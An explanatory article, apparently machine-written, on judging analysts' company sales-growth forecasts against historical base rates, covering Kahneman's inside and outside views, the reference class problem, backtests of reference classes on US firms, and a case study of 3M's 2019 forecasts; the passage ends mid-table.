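# Inside and outside views in forecasting company growth: what it means when analysts' forecasts sit near or far from the historical distribution

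## What inside and outside views are, and how a forecast gets a percentile

A forecaster can predict a company's growth in two ways. The inside view starts from the company's own details, such as its products, plans, orders and market. The outside view starts from how fast a group of similar companies, called the reference class, grew in the past. The share of the class that had some outcome, such as growth above 20% a year, is the base rate of that outcome. The forecaster can also compare any forecast with the growth rates in the reference class. The forecast may fall near the middle, in a tail, or beyond anything on record.

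### The two views

The terms come from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Kahneman's *Beware the ‘inside view’* traces the distinction to a project in the 1970s, when he persuaded officials in the Israeli Ministry of Education that high schools needed a curriculum on judgment and decision making. His team included experienced teachers, some of his psychology students and Seymour Fox, a curriculum expert and then dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education. After about a year of Friday meetings, they had a detailed syllabus, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. Kahneman then asked everyone to write down privately, before any discussion, how long it would take to hand the ministry a finished draft. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

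Next Kahneman asked Fox how other teams that had developed a curriculum from scratch had fared from the same stage onwards. Fox could think of quite a few. About 40% had never finished, and he knew of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average in skills and resources. Fox had known all this a few minutes earlier, when he wrote down an estimate much like everybody else's. The team debated for a few minutes and carried on. It finished the book eight years later, by which time the ministry's enthusiasm had faded, and nobody ever used it.

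The two-year estimate was an inside view. The team extrapolated from its plan and the time the first chapters had taken. But those chapters were easier than the rest, and the members' commitment was probably at its peak. Nobody could have foreseen the particular divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic tangles that followed. Each was improbable, but some such disruption was likely in a long project. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, blame overly optimistic forecasts on anchoring predictions on plans and scenarios while neglecting past statistics.

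Fox's recollections gave the outside view and what Kahneman calls a baseline prediction, which is the prediction one would make about a case knowing only its category. He means it as a starting point. Someone who has to guess a woman's height, knowing only that she lives in New York City, should guess the average for the city's women. If they then learn that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team, they should raise their guess.

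The story is weak evidence. Fox was working from memory, and Kahneman himself says the close match between Fox's estimate of seven to ten years and the actual eight was surely a fluke. Kahneman's general argument for the outside view is that a well-chosen reference class indicates roughly where the answer lies. A textbook team can finish a two-year plan at most two years early, but a company can grow many times faster than forecast, so a forecaster of growth has to worry about errors in both directions.

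### What analysts forecast, and why sales

A share's value depends on the cash that the company will eventually generate for its owners, and that cash starts with sales. In *The Base Rate Book*, published by the bank Credit Suisse, Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd (2016) call sales growth the most important driver of corporate value. Small differences in the growth rate compound into large differences in sales. A company with sales of $10 billion that grows 5% a year will have sales of $12.8 billion after five years; at 15% a year it will have $20.1 billion. Growth makes a company worth more only if the return on the money it invests exceeds the cost of that money. Still, an analyst who gets sales badly wrong will probably get profit wrong too, and sales are easier to forecast than profit.

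The 5% and 15% here are compound annual growth rates, meaning the constant yearly rates that would take sales from the starting level to the final one. The rate is the nth root of final sales divided by starting sales, minus one, where n is the number of years. Actual growth can vary from year to year.

Analysts at banks and research firms mostly publish point forecasts, which are single numbers without a range or probabilities. Data companies collect these forecasts, and the average or median for a company is its consensus forecast, which is also a single number. If three analysts expect growth of 4%, 6% and 11%, the consensus is 7% by the average and 6% by the median.

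### How fast US firms have grown

The broadest outside view for an American company is the record of all American companies. In *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2021) assembled annual accounts for 21,808 US firms from 1950 to 2019, excluding finance and real estate. They calculated inflation-adjusted sales growth over one, three, five and ten years. Each firm is counted once for every starting year with the data available, which gives about 272,000 one-year growth rates and 137,000 ten-year ones. The table shows the percentage of cases in each band, combining some of the original's narrower bands. A case exactly on a boundary belongs to the lower band.

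| Sales growth per year | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10% or worse | 18.60 | 14.05 | 11.12 | 7.11 |
| −10% to 0% | 17.98 | 20.48 | 21.40 | 21.76 |
| 0% to 5% | 13.59 | 17.82 | 21.17 | 27.25 |
| 5% to 10% | 11.65 | 14.33 | 16.34 | 20.09 |
| 10% to 15% | 8.24 | 9.06 | 9.70 | 9.95 |
| 15% to 25% | 9.73 | 9.81 | 9.38 | 8.30 |
| 25% to 45% | 8.60 | 7.46 | 6.46 | 4.07 |
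| Above 45% | 11.58 | 6.99 | 4.42 | 1.46 |
| Median growth | 4.93% | 4.32% | 4.13% | 3.91% |
| Mean growth (trimmed) | 10.62% | 7.01% | 5.75% | 4.62% |
| Standard deviation (trimmed) | 32.30 | 19.08 | 14.21 | 9.20 |

The median firm grew by 4.93% over one year and by 4.13% a year over five years. Inflation-adjusted sales fell in more than a third of the one-year cases and nearly a third of the five-year cases.

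The distribution is lopsided because sales cannot fall by more than 100% but can rise without limit, and a firm that starts with almost no sales can grow by an enormous percentage. One case in forty more than tripled its sales in a single year. These cases raise the mean one-year growth rate to 115.7%, which fewer than 12 in 100 cases reached. Theising and colleagues therefore dropped the top and bottom 2.5% before computing the mean and the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Even after trimming, the one-year mean is more than double the median.

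The spread also narrows as the horizon lengthens, because a firm that has one year of extreme growth seldom has ten. If each year's growth were independent of the last, the standard deviation of the yearly rate should be roughly the one-year figure divided by the square root of the number of years. It would fall from 32.3 over one year to 18.6 over three, 14.4 over five and 10.2 over ten. The table shows 19.1, 14.2 and 9.2 for the three longer horizons. This is a crude check on trimmed figures, but it fits the finding Theising and colleagues report from earlier research that growth rates are hard to predict.

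Part of the narrowing may come from firms dropping out of the data. A firm needs sales figures at both ends of the period to be counted, and the survival rate falls from 97.25% over one year to 76.12% over five and 48.20% over ten. The ten-year column therefore leaves out firms that went bankrupt or merged. If most of the missing firms were failing, the column overstates growth. But many were acquired, and the direction of the error for those is unclear.

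### Working out the percentile

The percentile of a forecast is the share of the reference class whose actual growth was at or below the forecast number. With the individual cases to hand, one simply counts:

percentile = 100 × (cases with growth at or below the forecast) ÷ (all cases)

Calculating a percentile this way requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, which is an advantage because growth rates do not follow a bell curve. In *Bayes and Base Rates*, Mauboussin and Callahan (2026) found that among US companies with starting sales of $2 billion to $5 billion, about one case in a thousand grew by 55% to 60% a year for five years, compared with effectively none under a bell curve.

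A reader who has only a table can find a forecast's percentile by adding up the rows up to that forecast. For a forecast of 15% growth over the next year, those are the first five rows of the one-year column, which sum to 18.60 + 17.98 + 13.59 + 11.65 + 8.24 = 70.06. The forecast is at the 70th percentile, and about 30 firms in 100 did better. If a forecast falls inside a band, the table gives only limits. A forecast of 12% lies between the 62nd and 70th percentiles, and interpolating in a straight line puts it near the 65th.

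If the analyst expects 15% a year for longer, the same five rows sum to 75.74 over three years, 79.73 over five and 86.16 over ten. The percentile rises because one good year is enough to meet the one-year forecast, whereas growing 15% a year for a decade means multiplying sales by about four. About three firms in ten exceed 15% over one year, but only about one in seven exceeds it over ten, so a percentile has to be read together with its horizon.

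Inflation can change the percentile nearly as much. The table's growth rates are net of inflation, while analysts' forecasts generally include the price rises they expect. For companies with starting sales of $2 billion to $5 billion, *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026) found average five-year growth of 6.9% a year as reported and 3.7% after inflation. With inflation at 3%, a forecast of 15% is about 11.7% in real terms. Its five-year percentile is then about 73, compared with 80 without the inflation adjustment.

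The percentile also depends on the reference class. *The Base Rate Book* has a similar table for the world's thousand largest listed companies, also net of inflation, in which growth of 15% a year for five years is near the 86th percentile. The class of all US firms is crude for any particular company because it mixes very large firms with ones that have a few million dollars of sales, and choosing a better class is a separate problem.

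### Forecasts and outcomes

Each entry in the table is an actual outcome for a company, whereas a point forecast is most naturally read as the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This makes a forecast's percentile difficult to interpret. For example, a company might have an even chance of winning a contract that will determine its sales for the year. If it wins, sales will grow by 40%; if it loses, they will fall by 10%. A careful analyst forecasts the average, 15%, which is at the 70th percentile of the one-year column. But the analyst knows that the company will not grow by 15%, because the outcome will be at either the 87th percentile or the 19th.

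Suppose a forecaster knows only that each company is American. The forecaster should then give every company the same forecast. If that forecast is the trimmed mean of 10.62%, it is at about the 63rd percentile, above the middle because the long right tail pulls the mean up. No forecast is near a tail, although 11.58% of the companies will grow by more than 45%. The forecaster knows that such companies exist but can't tell which they are. A better-informed forecaster can separate the companies more, so the forecasts will spread out, but they will spread as widely as the outcomes only if the forecaster can foresee everything.

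*The Base Rate Book* compares analysts' consensus forecasts of three-year sales growth for about a thousand of the world's largest companies, as of September 2016, with actual three-year growth since 1950. The forecasts had a standard deviation of 8.3% and the outcomes one of 18.7%. Mauboussin and colleagues read the gap as overconfidence, a range of expectations too narrow for what history suggests. But good forecasts would also vary less than outcomes. If each forecast is a true average of the possibilities, the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by that of the outcomes equals the correlation between the two. The ratio here is 0.44, so the spread of the forecasts would be exactly right if they correlated 0.44 with the results, and too wide if the correlation were lower. The forecasts also come from a single date, while the outcomes cover 65 years of booms and recessions, which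 makes the outcomes vary more. Analysts may well be overconfident, but showing it would require asking each of them for a range and counting how often the result fell outside it.

One way to avoid comparing a single number with a distribution is to forecast a distribution. Theising (2024), in *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables*, uses the growth rates in the reference class as the forecast, from which the user can take a range or a single number. Analysts rarely publish distributions, so in practice their single number is compared with one, and the percentile needs interpreting.

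By definition, five firms in every hundred end up above the 95th percentile. An analyst whose point forecast puts a company there is claiming that its average prospect, counting the disappointing possibilities, is better than what 95 firms in 100 achieved. That is a much stronger claim than saying the company might be one of the five. Whether it is reasonable depends on how much the analyst can know in advance, and Kahneman and Tversky's rule for revising a forecast starts from an estimate of that.

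## Choosing the comparison group: a backtest on 21,808 US firms

Whether a forecast looks ordinary or extreme depends on which past cases it is compared with, and every company belongs to many possible comparison groups. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Theising traces it to the logician John Venn, who in 1888 considered a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis). A forecaster could estimate how long the man has left from the record for all humans, all males, Englishmen of at least fifty, or consumptive patients. He belongs to all four groups, and each gives a different estimate. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named such groups reference classes.

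The philosopher Alan Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of this problem arise for all the main accounts of probability, including the one that defines a probability as someone's degree of belief rather than as a frequency within a group. An analyst who offers a purely personal judgement still has to decide which past companies should inform it.

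The choice of comparison group can matter a great deal for forecasts of company growth. In *The Impact of Intangibles on Base Rates*, Mauboussin and Callahan (2021) calculated sales growth from 1984 to 2020, not adjusted for inflation, for members of the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares. Suppose an analyst expects a healthcare company with sales of $60 billion to grow by 8% a year for five years. The table shows five-year growth in four comparison groups that all fit this company.

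| Reference class | Cases | Median growth per year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | 64,252 | 6.5% | 16.4% |
| Healthcare companies | 4,282 | 10.4% | 30.6% |
| Companies with sales of $50–100 billion | 629 | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| Healthcare companies with sales of $50–100 billion | 50 | 2.0% | 7.4% |

The forecast is below the median for healthcare companies and well above the median for companies this large. The last class matches the company most closely, but it has only 50 cases. The same company can contribute several overlapping five-year periods, so those 50 cases probably come from a handful of companies. Narrowing the class removes companies that have little in common with this one, but it may leave too few cases to show how widely outcomes vary.

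### Picking the class that suits

An analyst can cite healthcare to make the 8% look cautious, and a critic can cite large companies to make it look reckless. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010) calls this reference class tennis in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. His example was a dispute about whether self-improving AI would transform the world. One participant classed the idea with failed prophecies of a new age, while the economist Robin Hanson classed it with the jumps in economic growth that came with farming and industry. Yudkowsky could have classed it with the origin of life. Each class led to the prediction that its proponent already favoured. In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky wrote that people in such cases perform "a selective search for a reference class that supports a foregone conclusion".

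Yudkowsky accepts the outside view for some questions. If a student planned to finish the last three assignments nine or ten days early but finished them only one or two days early, a plan to finish the next one eight days early deserves little weight. The new assignment resembles the past ones as closely as they resemble each other. He doubts that this is true of events without close precedent.

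In *Taboo “Outside View”*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) has a different complaint, which is about the term itself. He had heard people use it for extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts and distrusting any claim that sounds strange, among other things, and he guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class at all. He thinks these looser practices benefit from the good reputation that reference classes have earned in forecasting research. He recommends dropping the term but continuing to use reference classes. His complaint has little force against an analyst who names the class and shows the data, but Yudkowsky's still applies, because that analyst may have chosen the class for the answer it gives.

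Hanson's reply to Yudkowsky suggests choosing between rival ways of classifying a case by comparing their track records. That is hard for the arrival of a new kind of intelligence, but sales growth has hundreds of thousands of recorded outcomes, so one can check how well each kind of class would have done. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025), statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for a forecaster who makes many predictions at once, but they cannot settle which class is right for any one individual. Both points apply to forecasts of company growth.

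### How the backtest works

A backtest makes forecasts for past dates using only the data available at the time. Theising and colleagues used their data on US firms to run one, choosing reference classes by one company trait at a time. They call each trait a reference variable. Theising later extended the backtest to combinations of traits. Before this work, the 2015 edition of *The Base Rate Book* had sorted companies into eleven classes by sales (ten equal groups and one more for the top 1%), but nobody had tested whether these classes produced good forecasts.

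For a one-year forecast, the single-variable test goes like this:

1. Take one company in one past year, say 2000, and set aside everything that happened afterwards.
2. Collect as candidates all the company-years in an earlier window whose later growth was already on record in 2000. With a 30-year window, these are the years 1970 to 1999.
3. Rank the candidates on the reference variable. This might be the change over six years in operating margin, which is operating profit as a percentage of sales. Keep the 2.5% of candidates whose ranks are nearest the company's, half of them above it and half below.
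4. Use the growth that these cases went on to achieve as the forecast distribution for the company.
5. Look up how much the company actually grew in the following year, and find the percentile of that growth within the distribution.
6. Repeat for every company and year with the necessary data, which gives between 100,000 and 300,000 percentiles, depending on the settings.

Step 5 uses the formula for the percentile of a forecast, with the actual outcome in place of the forecast. If the classes are good, the percentiles from step 6 should be evenly spread, with about 10% of companies finishing below the 10th percentile of their class, half below its median, and so on. Forecast distributions with this property are called calibrated.

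The researchers tried windows of 5, 10, 20 and 30 years and classes of 1%, 2.5% and 5% of the candidates, and they required at least 20 cases in a class. They compared ranks because the raw figures include extreme values. At least one observation in forty has an operating margin below −800%, usually because the company had almost no sales. They also built a new class for each company, because fixed groups exclude close matches just across a boundary. For example, a company just under the upper limit of a size group is compared only with smaller companies, not with those just over the limit.

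To score a method, the researchers checked nine points: the 1st, 5th, 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th, 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles. If 90% of companies finished at or below the 91st percentile of their class instead of the 90th, the gap at that point is one percentage point, or 0.01. The score is the sum of the nine gaps, where zero is perfect and 4.5 is the worst possible.

### The scores

The table gives the best score each kind of class achieved at each horizon. The margin-change figures come from Theising and colleagues. The rest come from Theising, whose rerun of the margin test gave slightly different numbers, such as 0.0157 where the table has 0.0155.

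| Reference class | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several variables combined | 0.0045 | 0.0146 | 0.0179 | 0.0275 |
| Past change in operating margin | 0.0155 | 0.0286 | 0.0312 | 0.0432 |
| All firms | 0.0454 | 0.0924 | 0.1428 | 0.2845 |
| Size classes | 0.0516 | 0.1028 | 0.1600 | 0.2270 |
| Industry groups | 0.0653 | 0.1423 | 0.2136 | 0.2561 |

The margin change is measured over six years for the one-year and ten-year forecasts, seven years for the three-year forecasts and ten years for the five-year forecasts. Theising and colleagues suggest that margins reflect a lot about competition and a company's position in its market, so a company with rising margins is probably getting stronger. They did not test this intuition.

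Industry classes did worse than no selection at all over one, three and five years, even though analysts' reports usually compare a company with others in the same business. Finer industry classes did worse still, with a one-year score of 0.0935. Part of that may be due to their smaller size, which makes extreme percentiles harder to estimate. Even in an ideal class of 20, an outcome has a one-in-21 chance of falling below every member. Theising also cites earlier research that found similar distributions of growth rates across very different firms, which would mean that industry adds little information.

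The best one-year method uses nine variables. Seven describe the company now: sales, operating margin, total assets, shareholder equity, the ratios of share price to book value and to earnings, and beta, which measures how strongly the share price moves with the market. The other two are the past year's sales growth and margin change. Few past cases would match a company closely on all nine, so Theising used principal component analysis, which condenses overlapping variables into a few combinations, and kept three. For each combination, the method selects the past cases ranked closest to the company. It then pools the three sets, so a case needs to resemble the company on only one combination. For forecasts from 2018, the method selected about 1,070 of 109,792 candidate cases.

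The methods differ less than they appear to in the table. A score of 0.0045 means an average gap of 0.05 percentage points at the nine checked percentiles. The average gap is 0.17 points for the margin-change classes, 0.5 for all firms and 0.7 for industry groups. Someone who wants a range that contains next year's growth for 90% of companies could use any of these classes and come close. Over ten years the choice matters more, because the average gap is 0.3 points for the best method and 3.2 for all firms.

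Chance also limits how precisely the best methods can be ranked. Even perfectly calibrated classes would score about 0.004 on average, rather than zero, with 300,000 independent cases, and about 0.007 with 100,000. Company outcomes are not independent, since a recession affects thousands of firms in the same year, so the score expected from chance is higher. The winning one-year score is therefore as good as perfect calibration would be expected to produce, and a method that scored 0.0065 may be no worse. Theising leaves open whether the differences are statistically significant.

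Theising also tried 67,420 combinations of variables and settings at each horizon and ranked them by this score. Each forecast used only earlier data, but Theising picked the winner using the whole record, so nobody in 1985 could have known which combination would win. Some of the winner's lead over the runners-up is probably luck. The methods were also tested on different periods. A method with a 30-year window can make its first one-year forecast in 1980, while one with a five-year window can start in 1955. The all-firms classes did best with five years of data, so their score partly reflects decades for which the winning method made no forecasts. These problems mostly affect the order of methods with similar scores. The advantage of margin changes over size and industry is large at every horizon, and I would be surprised if it vanished in a stricter test.

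### Calibration without information

Comparing a company with every other firm scores better than comparing it with firms of its own size because the score measures calibration but not sharpness. Sharpness is how narrow a forecast distribution is, and so how much information it gives about the particular company.

Suppose an economy has equal numbers of utilities and software companies. The utilities' growth rates are spread evenly between 0% and 10% a year, and the software companies' between 20% and 30%. If a forecaster puts them all in one class, the utilities' outcomes spread evenly over the lower half of the distribution and the software companies' over the upper half, so the class gets a perfect score of zero. A forecaster who keeps them in two separate classes also scores zero. Now an analyst predicts 22% growth for a utility. In the combined class, this forecast is at the 60th percentile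 and looks unremarkable. Among utilities, it is more than twice the highest growth on record. Both approaches get the same backtest score, but only the separate classes are useful for judging the forecast.

Real size classes have some of this advantage. In Mauboussin and Callahan's Russell 3000 data, companies that started with more than $100 billion of sales grew an average of 2.1% a year over five years, with a standard deviation of 7.4%. For all companies, the figures were 8.0% and 16.4%. A forecast of 15% a year for a giant company is 1.7 standard deviations above the average for its size, but only 0.4 above the average for all companies. Over one year, the calibration scores were 0.0516 for size classes and 0.0454 for all firms, a trivial difference that doesn't justify ignoring a giant company's size.

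Reference classes built on margin changes show a narrower spread of growth for companies with steady margins. Theising and colleagues constructed one-year classes for companies at different points in the ranking of six-year margin change, with 2018 as the base year. For a company in the middle, whose margin had barely moved, the class had median growth of 3.4% and a standard deviation of 12.5%. For a company at the 90th percentile, whose margin had risen fast, the median was 4.7% and the standard deviation 28.6%. At the 10th percentile, the median was roughly zero and the standard deviation 26.7%. Past margin changes are therefore more useful for judging how uncertain a company's growth is than for predicting how fast it will grow. A forecast of 20% growth is much more unusual for the company with the steady margin than for either of the other two.

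The pooling in the best multi-variable method is somewhat suspect for the same reason. It admits cases that resemble the company in only one respect, so it tends to produce broad classes, and this test doesn't penalize breadth. Theising may still be right that the method's success supports the outside view's reliance on broad and even superficial similarity.

A proper scoring rule grades calibration and sharpness together. It gives each forecast distribution a penalty once the outcome is known, and the penalty is lowest on average for the true distribution. Theising decided against using one for two reasons. First, a fair comparison needs every method to forecast the same cases, and different variables are missing for different companies. Growth over the previous ten years, for example, is missing for more than half of the observations. Second, the main aim was to find calibrated distributions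 for correcting biased forecasts. But sharpness matters for that too, because correcting towards the average of all firms moves every company's forecast towards the same number.

### Companies missing from the record

Like the table of US growth rates, the backtest covers only companies that lasted to the end of the forecast period, but an analyst making a ten-year forecast today does not know whether the company will last. In MOI Global's interview *Michael Mauboussin Shares His Investment Wisdom*, Mauboussin recommends the work of the management scholar Jerker Denrell, who calls this kind of problem the undersampling of failure. If many companies bet everything on rapid expansion and the losers disappear, the survivors' record will make the bet look better than it was.

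The backtest cannot reveal this error. The companies being forecast and the past cases in their classes have passed the same filter, so the percentiles can be evenly spread even if both groups are unrepresentative.

Reference variables also filter out companies. A four-year-old company has no six-year margin change, and this variable is missing for about 43% of the observations. Young companies often have the most extreme growth, so a variable could score well just by excluding these hard cases. Theising and colleagues checked for this by rerunning the test at each horizon on only the observations that had the winning variable. Margin changes still scored best. That supports the ranking, but an analyst still can't use the six-year change for a company with a shorter history.

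### When base rates move

Forecasting from any reference class assumes that the past relationship between the chosen variables and later growth will continue. Longer forecasts have to rely on older evidence. A ten-year forecast made in 2018 can use only cases that began by 2008, and with a 30-year window some of them began in 1979. With that window, the backtest can score ten-year forecasts made from 1989 to 2009, so the ten-year scores reflect only about three decades of business conditions, despite the large number of companies.

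At the one-, three- and five-year horizons, the all-firms classes did best with only the last five years of cases, as one would expect if the overall distribution of growth changes over time. Margin-change classes did best with 30 years of cases, which suggests that the link between margins and growth has been steadier. This evidence is only suggestive, because the five-year and 30-year windows cover different test years.

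Mauboussin and Callahan became interested in the question because of Amazon. In 2016, one analyst was forecasting that Amazon's sales would grow 16% a year until 2025, and they found that no company with sales of $100 billion or more had ever grown at a mid-teens rate for that long. By June 2021, analysts expected Amazon to reach the sales forecast for 2025 by the middle of 2022. One exception is weak evidence that the distribution has changed, however. Few companies have ever been that large, so the lack of a precedent was weaker evidence against the forecast than it seemed.

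Their broader argument is that companies that depend on intangible assets, such as software, drug formulas and secret recipes, should have both bigger successes and steeper declines. A company can copy software for almost nothing, so a successful product can grow very quickly. But a better product can make the old one worthless, leaving no factory or stock to sell. Mauboussin and Callahan estimate that Russell 3000 companies invested about $1.8 trillion in intangibles in 2020, more than twice the $800 billion they invested in physical assets. If the argument is correct, growth rates should now vary more than the historical record suggests.

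To test it, Mauboussin and Callahan used a ranking of industries by reliance on intangible assets that three finance professors had derived from the prices paid in company takeovers. Healthcare came first, followed by technology, consumer businesses and manufacturing. Median five-year growth followed the same order, at 10.4%, 7.9%, 6.0% and 5.0% a year, and so did the standard deviations. They conclude that base rates are widening in both directions. They infer this from the differences between industries and the shift in investment. Their industry comparison covers 1984 to 2020 as a whole and does not compare earlier years with later ones.

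Company size complicates the inference. About three-quarters of the healthcare cases started with sales below $1 billion, compared with about two-fifths of the manufacturing cases, and small companies' growth varies more in every industry. The table gives Mauboussin and Callahan's standard deviations of five-year growth by company size for three of the industries.

| Starting sales (2020 dollars) | Healthcare | Technology | Manufacturing |
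|---|---|---|---|
| All sizes | 30.6% | 16.5% | 13.1% |
| Up to $1 billion | 35.1% | 17.5% | 15.8% |
| $1–5 billion | 9.8% | 14.1% | 10.7% |
| $5–10 billion | 7.9% | 13.1% | 9.7% |
| $10–25 billion | 7.0% | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| $25–50 billion | 7.9% | 11.4% | 11.2% |

The very wide spread in healthcare companies' growth comes entirely from those with sales below $1 billion, many of them presumably drug developers whose growth depends on whether a product is approved. Above that size, healthcare companies' growth varied less than manufacturers'. Technology companies' growth varied more than manufacturers', clearly so at sales up to $10 billion but only slightly between $10 billion and $50 billion.

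An analyst who worries that old base rates are too narrow can therefore do better by matching the comparison group to the company's sector and size than by adding a general allowance for the modern economy. For a software company with $3 billion of sales, technology companies of similar size already have a wider spread than all companies in that size range (14.1% against 11.4%). For a drug company with $30 billion of sales, these data give no reason to widen the distribution.

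## 3M, 2019: analyst forecasts near the middle of the distribution

3M is an American conglomerate that makes adhesive tapes, abrasives, respirators and medical supplies. 3M (2019) reported sales of $32.8 billion for 2018, up 3.5% from 2017. To show how an analyst can apply the outside view, Theising compared 15 analysts' forecasts of 3M's growth over the following year, taken from the data company FactSet, with a reference class of 1,074 past cases. These cases were chosen by the method that had scored best in the one-year backtest.

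The forecasts ran from −2.35% to 3.26%, with a mean of −0.40%. The lowest was at the 28th percentile of the class, the mean at the 33rd and the highest at the 43rd. The median case in the class grew by 6.0%, so every analyst expected 3M to grow somewhat more slowly than that. Theising sees no sign of over-optimism and concludes that the inside and outside views roughly agree that 3M is an average company for sales growth.

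### What the agreement supports

The mean forecast of roughly flat sales did not depend on anything rare, since about a third of the class had sales growth of −0.40% or less and the other two-thirds did better. An analyst who forecast 40% growth would have had more to explain, because only 13% of the class grew faster than that.

Agreement is much weaker evidence that the analysts were skilled. Someone who had never heard of 3M could match the outside view exactly by forecasting the class median. A forecast's percentile can indicate that it is too extreme, but not that it is too ordinary, as analysts' forecasts for the chipmaker Nvidia were in 2023.

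The 3M class is also an odd match for 3M. More than 11% of its members grew by over 45% in a year, which a company with $33 billion of sales could hardly do without a very large acquisition. Theising and colleagues, who compared the same 15 forecasts with an earlier class based on margin changes, acknowledge that their classes include small firms and so have higher and more varied growth than classes based on size. They consider the wider range realistic, but it is probably too wide for a company as large as 3M.

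The one-year class's median of 6.0% may also be too high. Theising built three-year and five-year classes for 3M as well, using different variables for each, and their median growth was 2.8% and 2.4% a year. Among all US firms, the median hardly changes with the horizon, so most of the drop must come from the choice of cases. If the one-year median were lower, the analysts' forecasts would be closer to the middle of the distribution. They would still not look over-optimistic relative to history, but their exact percentiles are not very reliable.

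### The width of the analysts' range

The analysts' forecasts spanned 5.6 percentage points from lowest to highest, a range that covered only 14.71% of the outcomes in the reference class. The middle 80% of the class ran from about −19% to more than 45%. Theising warns that such a narrow range of forecasts could make people overconfident that the result will fall inside it.

That is a warning to readers of the forecasts, but it does not show that the analysts were overconfident. A point forecast is an average of the possible outcomes, so 15 analysts who reasoned perfectly from the same information would all publish the same number, even if each thought that sales could easily rise or fall by 10%.

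Suppose that each analyst privately has a full distribution in mind. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the distribution that pools all their views has two parts:

variance of the pooled view = average of the analysts' own variances + variance of their point forecasts

Published forecasts show only the second part, disagreement. If each analyst's own distribution has a standard deviation of 5 points, and their point forecasts have a standard deviation of 1.5, the pooled standard deviation is √(25 + 2.25), or about 5.2. Disagreement adds little to the uncertainty, and someone who looked only at the spread of the forecasts would put the standard deviation at less than a third of what each analyst does.

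The 14.71% is the share of cases in the class that fell inside the range, not the probability that 3M's growth would, because the analysts knew a lot about 3M that the class ignores. A better-matched class would be narrower. But even in a bell-shaped class with a standard deviation of 10%, instead of the actual 26%, a range 5.6 points wide could cover at most 22% of cases. The range was therefore too narrow to serve as a forecast of 3M's growth, whichever class one prefers.

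Du and Budescu (2018), in *How (Over) Confident Are Financial Analysts?*, studied more than 200,000 forecasts of American companies' earnings per share for the 2014 financial year. They counted how often the reported figure fell between the lowest and highest forecasts, which they call the hit rate. According to Fujiyama (2018), in a digest of the same title, the hit rate was about 70% when they pooled all the forecasts for a company. When they grouped forecasts by how long before the announcement analysts had issued them, it fell to around 45% for 100-day periods and 35% for 50-day periods.

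The 70% figure makes the analysts look more accurate than they were, because the pooled range mixes forecasts made more than 300 days before the announcement with ones made shortly before it. The lower rates are probably a better guide to a set like 3M's, if its 15 forecasts were current at about the same time. They are still only a rough guide, because earnings are harder to forecast than sales.

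One possible benchmark treats the forecasts as random draws from the same distribution as the outcome. With 15 forecasts, the outcome would then be equally likely to take any of 16 places in the ranking, and it would fall inside the range of forecasts in 14 of them, or 87.5% of the time. Actual hit rates are far lower. But good point forecasts should be closer together than random draws, so a low hit rate doesn't prove poor judgement.

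Budescu reads the results as overconfidence and told Fordham University that the study found a "strong and persistent pattern" of it. Fujiyama describes the study's aim more modestly, as providing a baseline for judging particular analysts. The modest reading is safer because no analyst in the study had stated the range that the researchers tested.

Better evidence of overconfidence comes from people who did state a range. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of the American stock market over ten years of quarterly surveys of finance chiefs, according to *Research*, an article from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business. The executives gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the market's return over the next year. Only 33% of the returns fell inside, according to McGraw Hill's *Overconfident CFOs*. The ranges were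 too narrow in calmer periods as well as during the financial crisis. Stock analysts may be better at judging one company's sales than finance chiefs are at judging the market.

### Growth before and after inflation

The 3M class measures growth after inflation, and Theising does not mention taking expected inflation off the analysts' forecasts before comparing them with it.

About 11% of the class had growth between −5% and 0%, and 14% between 0% and 5%, so one point of growth corresponds to about 2.2 percentiles just below zero and 2.9 just above. Subtracting two points of inflation, roughly the American rate in 2019, would lower the forecasts for 3M by four to six percentiles. The table shows both possibilities, along with 3M's actual growth after inflation, which was about −3.9%.

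| | Percentile if the forecasts were already net of inflation | Percentile if they still included inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest forecast | 28 | 24 |
| Mean forecast | 33 | 28 |
| Highest forecast | 43 | 37 |
| Actual growth | 25 | 25 |

The forecasts don't look over-optimistic relative to the class in either column. If they still included inflation, the result fell just above the bottom of the analysts' range. If they did not, 3M did worse than even the most pessimistic analyst expected.

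The same mistake matters more when growth rates in the class are less spread out. In Theising's classes for 3M, 29% of cases grew between 0% and 5% a year over five years, and 38% did over ten. Lowering a forecast from 4% to 2% would move it down more than 11 percentiles over five years and 15 over ten.

Other evidence doesn't settle which column is right, because Theising doesn't say when the analysts issued their forecasts. Theising gives 2018 as the base year and January 2021 as the download date, a year after 3M reported its 2019 results. On 28 January 2019, the day before 3M reported its 2018 results, Ogg (2019), in *Earnings Preview*, gave the consensus forecast for 2019 sales as $33.4 billion. That was 1.9% above 2018 sales, while Theising's mean is a fall of 0.40%.

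The gap has two plausible explanations. Theising may have subtracted inflation from forecasts made early in the year, since 1.9% less two points is close to −0.40%. Or the forecasts may be in current dollars but date from later in 2019, after analysts had become more pessimistic. In that case the analysts already knew part of the year's results and deserve less credit for a mean forecast that was close.

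### What happened in 2019

3M (2020) reported that its sales fell by 1.9% to $32.1 billion in 2019. During the year, the company repeatedly lowered its guidance (its own forecast) for organic growth, which leaves out acquisitions, sales of businesses and changes in exchange rates.

| Date | Guidance for organic growth in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Before 29 January 2019 | 2% to 4% |
| 29 January | 1% to 4% |
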